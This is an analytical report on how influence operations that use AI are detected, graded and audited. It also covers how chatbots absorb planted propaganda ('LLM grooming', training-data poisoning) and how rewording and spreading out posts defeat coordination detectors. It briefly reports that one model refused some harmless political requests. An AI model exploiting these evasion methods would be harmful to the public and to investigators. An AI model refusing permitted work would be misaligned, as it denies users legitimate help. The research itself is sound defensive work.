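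The operators had probably invented them. VIGINUM, the French agency that investigates foreign interference online, and independent researchers found that the operators had exploited technical flaws in the organisations' websites to add the notices without the administrators' knowledge. The apparent evidence of an audience was therefore the operation's own output. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), published 51 weeks after the first report, moved the operation down to Category 2.

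Outsiders could correct the grade because the evidence was on public websites, but only OpenAI had the information needed to correct a mistake about who had typed the prompts.

By then the operation had also returned and changed its methods. VIGINUM observed that the operation's use of AI-generated images had fallen sharply since Meta and OpenAI published their reports. The operators now asked ChatGPT to write video scripts in Russian, cut them into two-sentence pieces and write a prompt for each piece, apparently for another company's video model. ChatGPT then translated the scripts into French.

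The operation's main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. Its videos did somewhat better, with 87 to 63,300 views each. The ban and the publicity had changed how the operators worked but had not stopped them.

### How far to trust the reports

Threat reports can't show what a typical operation looks like. Anthropic says it selects the most notable and novel cases rather than typical misuse. An average of the published grades would therefore reflect which cases the companies chose as much as the operations themselves.

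Attribution is hard for outsiders to check because much of the evidence is private, but they could still check some facts about the Burke Institute. OpenAI reported that in a sample of 36 articles from the institute's website, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Quiroz-Gutierrez contacted academics whom the institute listed as experts, and one learned only then that it was using her name. Some of the other listed experts had died before the institute existed. UNICEF denied being a partner of the institute.

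These checks confirm that the website misled its readers, but they don't show that Russians were promoting it. The evidence for that is largely prompts and account records that only OpenAI has seen. The institute insisted it was legitimate and said that other people's use of its publications did not prove cooperation. OpenAI could not determine how the Russian users were connected to a few people in Israel who had apparently represented the institute at conferences.

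Evidence from separate sources can strengthen an attribution. Anthropic linked the Bangui user to Politology, a former Wagner organisation that Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to have taken over. Forbidden Stories has described 76 leaked internal documents in which Politology's staff report on disinformation and election interference in Africa and Latin America. The documents show that Politology does this kind of work, but not that the Bangui user worked for it.

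The companies also have interests of their own. In June 2026, OpenAI reported on Chinese comments about AI data centres. OpenAI needs data centres, so it benefits if readers associate opposition to them with China. The same report described a network that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI did acknowledge that Americans had genuine concerns about electricity prices, and it gave "Tech and Tariffs" the lowest possible grade.

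It is hard to predict which way a company's interests would bias its grade, because a frightening case makes its investigators look vigilant and a harmless one makes its product look safe. Readers can trust a grade more when the company names the posts and outlets it is based on, as OpenAI did with "Stop News".

Threat reports don't cover operators who run open models on their own machines, unless those operators also use a monitored chatbot. Colleagues of the Chinese user behind the status reports apparently ran models this way. If banned operators switch to running open models themselves, the number of published cases could fall while the number of operations rises.

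Each AI developer decides whether, how often and in what form to publish threat reports, unless a law requires them. Jessica Brandt, who used to direct the US intelligence centre on foreign influence, argued in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that AI companies should publish these reports routinely, as social media companies have done. Regular reports would give researchers and journalists leads to follow and let other companies act on the findings. They would also make it easier to tell a change in operations from a change in what companies choose to publish.

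### Why companies hold back detail

Publicity can give an operation the audience it failed to find. Nimmo advises investigators to tell the platforms about a Category 3 operation but not to tell the public immediately, because press coverage could lift it to Category 4. For an operation in Category 1 or 2, he suggests it may be better for investigators to keep watching until they are confident who is behind it. He recommends urgent action for Categories 5 and 6.

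By this reasoning, some of the disclosure delay is deliberate and useful. Investigators had studied Secondary Infektion while it was still getting almost no response, so they could recognise its methods and expose it when its leak entered the British election campaign in 2019.

Publishing details also helps operators hide. "Stop News" used fewer images after the reports about it. The operators of "Trolling Stone" and "No Bell" removed long dashes from their articles, presumably because many readers take them as a sign of AI writing. Removing them garbled a sentence in one article on a Ghanaian site. Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi operator to open new accounts and has built tools to recognise the operator's habits. A full description of those tools would show the operator what to change.

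Innocent people may need protection too. In 2020, Twitter released data on 23,750 accounts in a Chinese operation but held back another 150,000 because hackers had stolen them from real users. Jackson and colleagues warn that a mistaken attribution can also lead platforms to silence people expressing their own views.

Companies can limit these risks by giving some readers more detail than others. Anthropic printed a sample of the 70 sites' addresses and made the full list available separately.

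None of these reasons justifies leaving out the date of a ban, because the operator already knows when the account stopped working. The date of the first suspicion is slightly more sensitive, because it could reveal which activity gave the operator away, but a company could give the month without saying what the activity was. With those two dates, readers could calculate the delays for every published case.

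### Operations the scale misjudges

The Breakout Scale works best for operations that need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that it fails for operations that don't. The paper's main example is a commercial service that used fake personas to promote political views for its clients. Anthropic exposed the service in April 2025 and said at the time that operations that rely on relationships and a place in a community needed new measures in addition to the scale.

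Under the proposed framework, investigators would also assess individual conversations between people and AI, community integration (how far false personas have become accepted members of a group), and information inherent to the models. An operation like the Social Design Agency's doctored encyclopedias could succeed by changing what chatbots tell people, even if hardly anyone visited its pages.

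Anthropic's own cases show why such additions might matter. People who worked for media outlets of the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK had an AI agent study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist. They then used a copy of his account to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know an AI was helping write the replies. The operators analysed almost 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. They also sent a made-up news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

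This operation is in Category 2, the same category as the 70 news sites that almost nobody read. That is correct under the scale's rules, since the content did not spread beyond the operation's own channels. But a message from a trusted friend is probably more persuasive than an article on an unknown website, and someone in Iran who acts on such a message could be in danger.

The campaign from the United Arab Emirates had an even narrower target, the diplomats at the UN Human Rights Council. Its operator wrote testimony for two people to deliver there as though they were independent witnesses, and avoided any mention of the Emirates.

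Anthropic is inconsistent about what happened next. In its summary of trends, it says that someone delivered ghost-written testimony in a live session of the council, but in its account of this case, it says it can't confirm that the testimony reached its audience. Anthropic placed the campaign in Category 3 because of the campaign's social media activity and said that a higher category would require evidence of broad public attention or an effect on policy.

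EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* compares the Breakout Scale with alternatives such as the Impact-Risk Index, and notes that they use different terms for impact. A better scale could help investigators notice a dangerous operation with a small audience and report it sooner, but it would not by itself show the operation's effect. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that networks, narratives and platform figures are only intermediate measures, which become meaningful when they help estimate an effect.

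That applies to community integration too. A persona can spend a year in a group, make friends there and change nobody's mind. An evaluator would need to know what the activist's contacts would have believed or done if they had never received the false headline. A survey of thirty people could detect only a very large effect. Interviews could show whether any of the contacts had believed the headline or passed it on, but someone would first have to tell them that the messages were not from their friend.

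## Early warning signs and how to test them

Most threat reports describe operations that have already reached whatever audience they were going to reach. A leading indicator would give an earlier warning. It has to appear before an operation takes effect and predict which operations will later matter. Someone also has to record it at the time, because an investigator who knows how an operation turned out can usually find something ominous in its past.

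Prediction is the hardest requirement because testing it means studying failed operations as well as successful ones. Suppose 60 of 100 operations set up their websites more than a year in advance. Six of those 60 later reach a large audience, and so do four of the other 40. Most of the successful operations prepared early, but early preparation does not predict success, because the success rate is 10 per cent in both groups.

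Early on, investigators mostly see signs of activity, such as new websites, batches of new accounts and bursts of posts. These show that somebody is preparing or running an operation. A sign of effect would be a change in what people believe or do, such as a shift in opinion that appears only among voters who saw the material. Engagement by real users shows that people noticed the content, but not that it changed their minds.

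### Doppelganger's return in October 2026

Doppelganger, the Russian operation that imitates news websites, began a new campaign on 7 October 2026, ahead of elections in Israel, the United States and France. *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), a report by Alethea, an American company that investigates online manipulation, attributes the campaign with high confidence to two Russian firms, the Social Design Agency and Structura. Leaked plans from the Social Design Agency had named Israel and France as targets.

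More than 50 accounts on X posed as Israelis or French voters. The supposed Israelis wrote in English that America was abandoning their country and that Democrats had turned against it. The supposed French voters blamed President Macron's spending on defence and Ukraine for cuts at home. Each account posted once. More than 1,000 other accounts then quoted these posts in replies under popular posts by politicians, news outlets and sports accounts. The replies contained no added text, so many keyword-search tools would have missed them. Links in the original posts led through a chain of redirects to fake articles on copies of the Israeli site Walla! and the French sites Le Parisien and Le Point.

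| Date | Sign | Could an outsider have seen it before the posts? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2025 | Someone registers two imitation French news addresses seven seconds apart, and an Israeli one 90 minutes later | Yes, in domain records, about 17 months before |
| 6–7 September 2026 | Someone creates the 50 or more personas | Yes, X could, a month before |
| 5 October 2026 | Someone creates most of the amplifying accounts, apparently within 8.5 hours | Yes, X could, two days before |
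| 7–9 October 2026 | The personas post in three synchronised waves | No |
| 7–9 October 2026 | The amplifying accounts produce an estimated 150,000 quote-posts | No |
| By 10 October 2026 | The posts have drawn little authentic engagement | No |

The domain registrations gave the longest warning. Doppelganger had imitated all three outlets before, and for two of them it reused an old address with a new ending. Anyone watching for new addresses that resembled its earlier ones could have found these in May 2025. But fraudsters and speculators register imitation addresses too, and an address alone doesn't show which election it is for. Alethea doesn't say how many similar registrations were never followed by an operation, so we can't tell from its report how well this sign predicts an operation, let alone an effective one.

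The batches of new accounts gave less warning, but X could have acted on them on its own. Nearly all the amplifying accounts had blank profiles and names made up of a common first name and an American surname followed by four random characters.

The detection delay depends on what counts as the start. X was suspending accounts within three days of the first posts, but that was almost 17 months after the domains were registered. Either way, Alethea disclosed the operation quickly, publishing its findings before the American vote on 3 November.

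The 150,000 quote-posts say very little about the campaign's audience, and a careless measure could turn them into evidence of success. Rushing and Xu (2025), in *Quantifying the Engagement Effectiveness of Cyber Cognitive Attacks*, propose this score:

E = (0.1 × views + 0.3 × likes + 0.7 × comments + 1.0 × shares) / posts

They describe the weights as illustrative. If an analyst counted the quote-posts as shares of about 50 original posts, Doppelganger would score at least 3,000 per post, even though its own accounts did the sharing. Excluding those accounts would fix that mistake, but a view would still count the same whether the viewer believed the post or laughed at it.

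### A real signal that people misread

In the same week, a real change in internet traffic convinced many people that Russian accounts had gone silent. Ukrainian drones struck three data centres run by Yandex, a Russian technology company, between 7 and 11 October. Posts on X then claimed that Russian-run accounts had vanished from communities supporting Donald Trump, Reform UK and the German party AfD. Six of those posts drew 6.3 million views.

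Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* traced the claim to a chart of automated traffic from Yandex's network. Most of that traffic comes from the software that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine, so the chart contained no information about social media accounts.

Graphika counted the posts in AfD-related communities. It found 40,365 on Sunday 11 October, 4 per cent fewer than a week earlier. Over the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday count had risen or fallen by as much as 38 per cent. Without those earlier counts, the drop might have looked like confirmation.

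### How coordination detection works

Investigators who have no particular suspect can search a large set of accounts for groups that behave unusually alike. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior integrating evidence from multiple indicators*, describe a version of the usual procedure, which has four steps:

1. Choose a behaviour that accounts can share, such as reposting the same post, using the same hashtag or linking to the same page.
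2. Build a network in which each link records how similar two accounts are.
3. Set a threshold and remove the links that fall below it.
4. Inspect the clusters that remain.

In the second step, rare items count for more than popular ones. If n of N accounts used an item, its weight is ln(1 + N/n). Among 1,000 accounts, a hashtag that 500 of them used has a weight of 1.1, while a web link that only five used has a weight of 5.3. Multiplying each account's counts by these weights gives a list of numbers, x, and the similarity of accounts a and b is

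s = (xₐ · x_b) / (|xₐ| |x_b|)

This is 0 if the accounts share nothing and 1 if they used the same items in the same proportions.

Thresholds have to be strict because there are so many pairs of accounts. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) covered 49,333 accounts, which form about 1.2 billion pairs. The researchers kept only the top 0.001 per cent of similarity scores, which could still leave up to 12,000 links, and then examined the largest groups by hand.

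A single similarity threshold for all accounts can also be badly wrong, because busy accounts overlap by chance. In data on a Cuban operation, Silva and colleagues found two pairs of accounts with almost the same similarity, about 0.74. They then estimated how similar each pair would have been if accounts had picked hashtags at random, with popular hashtags picked proportionally more often. The less active pair had under a 1 per cent chance of being that similar, but the busier pair had more than a 90 per cent chance, so its similarity was no reason for suspicion.

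Finding a cluster of accounts proves little by itself. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) searched for clusters in data on 26 known operations, looking at seven behaviours separately. Under one of their four definitions of chance, they found an unusually dense cluster in 192 of 199 cases, but only 143 of those clusters contained clearly more of the operation's accounts than a random group of the same size would. Many of the dense clusters consisted mostly of ordinary accounts.

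### How accurate the detectors are

Silva and colleagues tested eight versions of their method on nine operations that platforms had already identified. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen operation account as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The best version averaged about 0.75, but its results varied widely. It scored 1.0 on a Venezuelan operation and 0.34, worse than guessing, on an Iranian one.

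The method also requires an account to have at least ten posts of the relevant kind. Doppelganger's personas posted once each, so this rule would have excluded them before the analysis began. The amplifying accounts averaged roughly 150 quote-posts each and could have been included.

Tests like these may overstate the detectors' accuracy. Iannucci and colleagues got their best results with simple definitions of chance that ignore people's daily routines, which suggests that the labelled accounts made little effort to post at normal times. Platforms may have caught the operations that were bad at hiding, in which case accuracy on the rest will be lower.

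With AI, some forms of hiding take almost no effort. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) measured this by adding AI-written campaigns to real messages from up to 195 Telegram channels that covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran, without posting anything on Telegram. Each campaign channel had ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus a few that promoted an invented story. Because the researchers created the campaigns, they knew exactly which channels were part of them. The table gives the AUC of four detectors.

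| What the detector compares | Easier campaign | Harder campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 when channels copy one another | 0.36–0.53 when each channel rewords the story |
| Time of posting | 0.95–0.97 when all post within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 when they spread posts over six hours |
| Shared words | 0.86–0.93 for reworded stories with distinctive names | 0.74–0.80 for vague stories |
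| Similar meaning, across English and Russian | 1.00 at four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 at one vague post a day |

Matching identical text was no better than guessing once messages were reworded. Comparing meaning worked much better, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English, but it worked less well on quiet campaigns. Its AUC for those was 0.87 to 0.94, but an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one that belonged to the campaign.

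When set to catch 80 per cent of the campaign channels, the detector wrongly flagged at most 0.3 per cent of ordinary channels for the louder campaigns, but 16.6 per cent for the hardest quiet one. The errors were also uneven, affecting 27 per cent of channels aligned with Iran, 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Channels that relay the same news agencies or state outlets naturally resemble one another, so a detector tuned to find quiet campaigns can wrongly flag particular political communities.

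Signals that don't depend on wording may be more reliable when language models rewrite messages. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) found that detection improved significantly when the researchers also compared the apps that accounts used to post. Rewriting a message doesn't change the app that sends it.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when real operations are rare. Suppose a platform has 10,000 clusters of similar accounts and 20 of them are influence operations. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the real ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others will find 18 operations and flag about 100 innocent clusters. Only about 15 per cent of its alarms are real.

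The next table also applies the error rates from the Telegram study to the same 10,000 clusters. This is only an illustration, since the researchers measured those rates on individual channels.

| Detector | Operations found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.3% (loud campaigns) | 16 | 30 | 35% |
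| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 16.6% (a quiet campaign) | 16 | 1,657 | 1% |

A second detector could remove most of the false alarms if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. With the same detection and false-alarm rates of 90 and 1 per cent, it would leave about 16 real operations and one false alarm. But real detectors often make the same mistakes. For example, news channels that all relay one agency will look coordinated in both wording and timing.

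All of these alarms still detect only activity. If only two of the 20 operations would ever have found a real audience, about two of the 118 alarms would point to an operation that matters, and the detector would not show which two. A platform can reasonably use such a detector to decide what its investigators should check first, but suspending every flagged account would mostly punish innocent people.

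### Testing chatbots for planted claims

Some operators may be writing for chatbots rather than people, which researchers call "LLM grooming". The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that mainly republish Russian state media and influencers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

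Planted text can get into a chatbot's answers through web searches or its training data. Regular tests of the answers could reveal planted claims from either source before many users have seen them, but results so far differ widely between tests.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories from the Pravda network. About a third of the answers repeated the stories. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports a test from the following month, in which researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, five of them NewsGuard's. They repeated each question from two countries and collected 416 answers. Only 5 per cent supported a false claim, and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site, usually with some sign that the claim was disputed.

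All 34 answers that cited Pravda came from narrow questions on subjects that reputable outlets had barely covered. The researchers concluded that these gaps, called data voids, were the main problem, and they found little evidence of successful grooming. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as false. But their 416 answers came from only 13 questions, and most of the chatbots answered a repeated question almost identically each time, so the study provides much less information than 416 different questions would.

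Data voids and grooming can also occur together, as Lawfare has argued. An operator can look for a subject that nobody covers and fill the gap.

Two tests from the summer and autumn of 2026 add to the disagreement. Demos, a British think tank, analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the analysis, reports that roughly one answer in six supported or strengthened the claims and 52 per cent rejected them. In Armenia, Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (*How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, 2026) asked four chatbots whether internationally famous artists had criticised Prime Minister Pashinyan. Fake videos of two rock singers criticising him had circulated in March.

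| Test | Subject of the questions | Answers that repeated the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False stories from the Pravda network | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | Pravda claims, some of them widely debunked | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by one propaganda organisation | About 17% |
| Hovhannisyan and colleagues, September 2026 | Famous artists' criticism of Pashinyan | 46% (11 of 24) |

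The choice of questions probably explains much of this range. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, attribute the high figures mainly to the small scale of earlier studies, because researchers who assess answers by hand can test only a few models and questions. They built a system for larger audits and found that leading chatbots repeated and cited Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work had suggested. The rate was lower still for general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots gave the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. This is the best evidence so far about leading chatbots in general, but it doesn't rule out a high rate on a subject that almost nobody but the propagandists has written about.

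The Armenian result doesn't show whether the fake videos affected the chatbots' answers, because nobody had asked the chatbots the same question before March. One chatbot cited Serj Tankian of the band System of a Down as a critic, but he was not in the videos. The journalists could find no such criticism by him, so the chatbot may simply have made it up.

A useful test would start before a planted claim spreads and include similar false claims that nobody planted, for comparison. Suppose chatbots repeat the planted claims in 4 per cent of answers in January and 12 per cent in June, while the rate for the other claims rises from 4 to 7 per cent. The planting would account for about five points of the eight-point rise. Doppelganger's new articles would suit this test because Google has already indexed them and Alethea warns that chatbots, especially Grok, may cite them.

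### A sign in the training data

An even earlier sign may appear in the text that developers collect for training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

Propaganda pages appearing in the Common Crawl web archive are an early sign that the archive records automatically, but they don't reliably predict what a model learns. DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the openings of known propaganda articles to see whether it would complete them. The model reproduced an article by the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word. It could not reproduce text from a Doppelganger site, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages in 2023. Meta filters its data before training, which may explain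 the difference. DFRLab could not run the test properly for the Pravda network because most of its articles are newer than the model's training data.

Developers can still act on a sign like this without waiting for proof. *TildeOpen LLM* describes removing the Pravda sites, among others, from a multilingual model's training data. France's VIGINUM had exposed the network in February 2024. If enough developers do the same, nobody will learn how well the archive count predicts the answers of unfiltered models.

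### What model tests and simulations can forecast

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models will write social media posts that promote claims taken from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources. The researchers add new claims every week, so developers can't prepare a model for a fixed list. A model's integrity score is the share of answers in which it neither repeated the claim at full strength nor made it more harmful. In July 2026, the scores of 17 models ranged from 9 per cent for Ministral 14B to 91 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

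A high score doesn't always mean a model recognises propaganda. Claude Haiku 4.5 fully complied with only 70 per cent of requests to write about harmless political facts, so part of its score reflects general caution. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of those requests but only 18 per cent when the facts were critical of China.

These scores can help forecast which models would be easiest for an operator to use, and they can show when a new version becomes more compliant. Claude Opus 5 complied with 13 per cent of the propaganda requests, compared with about 3 per cent for its predecessor. But an operator needs only one model that complies. The three Ministral models complied about 90 per cent of the time, and they are small enough for operators to run on their own machines, where their use would not produce the signals that AI companies monitor. The test was entirely in English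 and did not measure whether the posts would persuade anyone.

Simulations also try to forecast the audience's reaction. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) built an artificial social network in which language models play both the public and the operators. They ran it in pairs, with 10,000 simulated civilians in each run and 1,000 operators added to one run of each pair. The estimated effect is the difference between the two runs in how far the civilians' views moved. The run without operators provides the counterfactual, which researchers can't observe in real life. Across 13 pairs, one campaign reduced trust in public institutions by an extra 0.34 points on a ten-point scale, and another raised trust in Russia by 0.13.

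The size of those effects depends largely on the researchers' assumptions. Each time a simulated civilian sees a post, a formula multiplies several numbers, including the post's persuasiveness as judged by a language model, the civilian's trust in its source and a rate that the researchers set. Doubling that rate would double each post's effect. Operators also made up one in eleven accounts, and about half the civilians interacted with them, which is far more contact than most known operations achieve. Olejnik and colleagues say that they are not estimating real-world persuasion.

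A simulation like this is more useful for comparing conditions. Researchers can run the same campaign with a different news feed and see how many more people encounter it, or find the stage at which a proposed warning sign first appears. They can also check in advance whether a planned study would record the data it needs.

Such comparisons are reliable only if the simulated public behaves like the real one. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested theirs against events that had not been used to build it. When war broke out between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the simulated Telegram channels produced two to three times their usual number of posts about the conflict, while the real channels produced more than ten times theirs. The simulated channels also resembled one another about 40 times as much as real ones did. The meaning-based detector, which had easily found loud campaigns in real data, wrongly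 flagged more than half of the ordinary channels in the simulation. To check IO Factory's effects in a comparable way, researchers would need a real campaign for which they knew who had seen the posts and how those people's views had changed.

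## Audits, data access and reporting duties

Testing a warning sign or estimating an effect requires records that companies hold and rarely have to share. Laws in the European Union and a few American states now require some companies to assess risks, hire auditors, report incidents or give access to their data. Lawmakers mostly had other harms in mind, so these duties cover influence operations unevenly.

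| Regime | Who must disclose what | To whom and by when | Delay it could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, risk assessments | Very large platforms and search engines: risks to elections and public debate, including from fake accounts | The European Commission every year; the public within three months of the audit report | Disclosure, slightly |
| EU Digital Services Act, audits | The same companies: an independent auditor's opinion on whether they comply | The same | None directly |
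| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40(12) | The same companies: data that is already public, such as posts | Eligible researchers, without undue delay | Detection |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40(4) | The same companies: internal data, such as exposure logs | Researchers whom a national regulator approves, usually within 80 working days | Evaluation |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that sign: tests for harmful manipulation, and serious incidents | The EU's AI Office; incidents within 2 to 15 days | Disclosure, but only to officials |
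| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models: critical safety incidents | A state emergency office within 15 days | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of such models: critical safety incidents | A state office within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois's SB 315, audits from 2028 | Large developers of such models: an annual independent audit | State authorities | Probably none |

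### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year the companies that run them must assess how their services could harm elections and public debate, including through deliberate manipulation with fake or automated accounts. Each company then pays an auditor to check its compliance.

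The first companies had to complete their risk assessments in August 2023 but published them around November 2024, after the first audits, so some of the contents were 15 months old when the public saw them. The assessments also describe types of danger rather than particular operations, so a platform can report that fake accounts threaten elections without revealing that it found 300 of them last week.

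Article 40 is more useful for measurement. Since 29 October 2025, researchers have been able to apply for internal data through the regulator in the country where the platform is based, which for most large platforms is Ireland. The regulator has 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, to decide, and the platform can then ask for changes. In the port case, a decision would have taken nearly 4 of the 20 months between publication and the university's estimate. The researchers could have prepared their survey while they waited.

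The Act sets no general period for keeping exposure logs. The Commission can order a platform to preserve data, but only once it has grounds for suspicion.

### The decision against X

The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, its first fine under the Act. It found that X's blue checkmarks deceived users, its advertising archive was inadequate, and the company had obstructed researchers. None of these findings concerned a particular influence operation.

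All three findings affect how easily outsiders can notice an operation. Anyone can buy a checkmark, including someone running a false persona. Many people still associate the badge with a confirmed identity, and replies from accounts that have one rank higher. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each application.

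Users of X's advertising archive had to know which advertiser they were looking for, because each search required one advertiser, one country and a period. They could not search by an advert's content or by who had paid for it. X also made them wait 200 seconds for each report, even an empty one, so checking 200 advertisers in all 27 EU countries would take 5,400 reports and twelve and a half days of waiting. The Commission got the same reports in 15 seconds without errors.

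Many adverts were missing from X's advert archive. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) describes a French study that recorded 31,362 adverts shown to 151 X users. In a random sample of 250, only 58 per cent were in the archive. In a larger sample from some of the biggest advertisers, 5,768 of 11,045 were there (52 per cent). Fabbri notes that the missing adverts probably included those from suspended or deleted accounts, which are the accounts that someone investigating a covert campaign would most want to see.

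X approved no researcher's application for public data before 26 January 2024, and by May 2024 it had rejected 95.8 per cent of applications. Successful applicants could collect a million posts a month for six months, a tenth of the monthly allowance under Twitter's old academic programme. Eady and colleagues collected 1.2 billion posts for their study of the 2016 election, which would take 100 years at a million a month.

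Under the plan described in the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has agreed to give eligible researchers free access to data, remove the ban on their scraping public posts from its terms, and have an outside auditor check the changes. The national regulators' joint board considered the audit measures too weak and the plan insufficient overall. The Commission still accepted the plan on 16 July 2026, after clarifying several points, and gave X six months to carry it out. If X takes the full six months, researchers will have waited more than 40 months for a right that took effect on 28 August 2023.

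The courts may still overturn the decision. X appealed in February 2026, and in September the US government asked to join the case on X's side, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). Cook and Chan reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) that the Commission was ready to defend the fine.

The Commission's inquiry into information manipulation on X, which is more relevant to influence operations, has moved more slowly. Proving that a platform handled manipulation badly is much harder than proving that an archive lacks a search box. The inquiry opened in December 2023 and was still running when the Commission imposed the fine two years later (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, 2026). In January 2026 the Commission widened its investigation of X's recommender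 systems (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had declared no campaign spending, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 23 per cent of the vote. Polls a few weeks earlier had put him far behind. Many people attributed his rise to TikTok.

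The authorities reacted within days.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2024 | First round |
| 4 December 2024 | Romania declassifies intelligence reports on the TikTok campaign |
| 5 December 2024 | The Commission orders TikTok to preserve data on election risks |
| 6 December 2024 | Romania's constitutional court annuls the election, two days before the run-off |
| 17 December 2024 | The Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok |
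| May 2025 | Romania holds the election again, without Georgescu |
| 8 October 2026 | The proceedings against TikTok are still open |

The intelligence reports described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote, and one user who had paid $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu. According to *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024), the court unanimously annulled the result, partly because of these findings. Nobody had estimated how many votes the campaign had changed.

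The official count shows why an estimate of the campaign's effect would have mattered. Georgescu had 2,120,401 votes, Elena Lasconi 1,772,500 and Marcel Ciolacu 1,769,760, and the top two were to go to a run-off. To fall to third place, Georgescu would have had to lose about 351,000 votes (3.8 per cent of all valid votes) if those voters had stayed at home, or about 233,000 (2.5 per cent) if they had split between the other two in the way that hurt him most. Either would be a very large effect for a covert campaign. But Lasconi beat Ciolacu to second place by only 2,740 votes, so a campaign far too weak to put Georgescu in the run-off could still have decided which of them he faced.

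In December 2024, the Romanian outlet Snoop reported that the tax authority had found that money from the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate, funded one of the TikTok campaigns that helped Georgescu. The party said someone had hijacked its campaign. In February 2025, the French agency VIGINUM described how accounts had flooded the comments under popular videos and how influencers had been drawn into promoting Georgescu. In September 2025, Romanian prosecutors charged him with offences against the constitutional order and blamed Russia for a broad campaign of interference. He denies wrongdoing.

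In April 2025, TikTok reported that it had removed six covert networks during 2024 for targeting Romanians, according to Agerpres' *TikTok riscă amenzi de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri* (2026). But TikTok also told the Commission that it had found no evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts tied to Georgescu's campaign, according to documents that the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee released in February 2026. Both statements can be true, since the six networks may have been smaller or supported other people.

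None of these inquiries estimated the effect on votes. The Venice Commission, a group of constitutional lawyers that advises European governments, warned in January 2025 that a court should not annul an election on classified intelligence alone and that an online campaign's influence is hard to prove. The repeat election can't serve as a comparison because the authorities had barred Georgescu and voters had spent five months arguing about the annulment.

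An estimate may still be possible. The Commission's order reached TikTok 11 days after the vote, when TikTok's exposure logs were probably still intact. European Interest's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on foreign interference acts* reports that the order covered national elections between 24 November 2024 and 31 March 2025. The repeat election in May fell outside that period. With the logs, researchers could compare how people voted in places where TikTok showed the campaign's videos more often with how they voted in places where it showed them less often. TikTok probably showed Georgescu's videos most to people who already liked him, so they would have to account for that.

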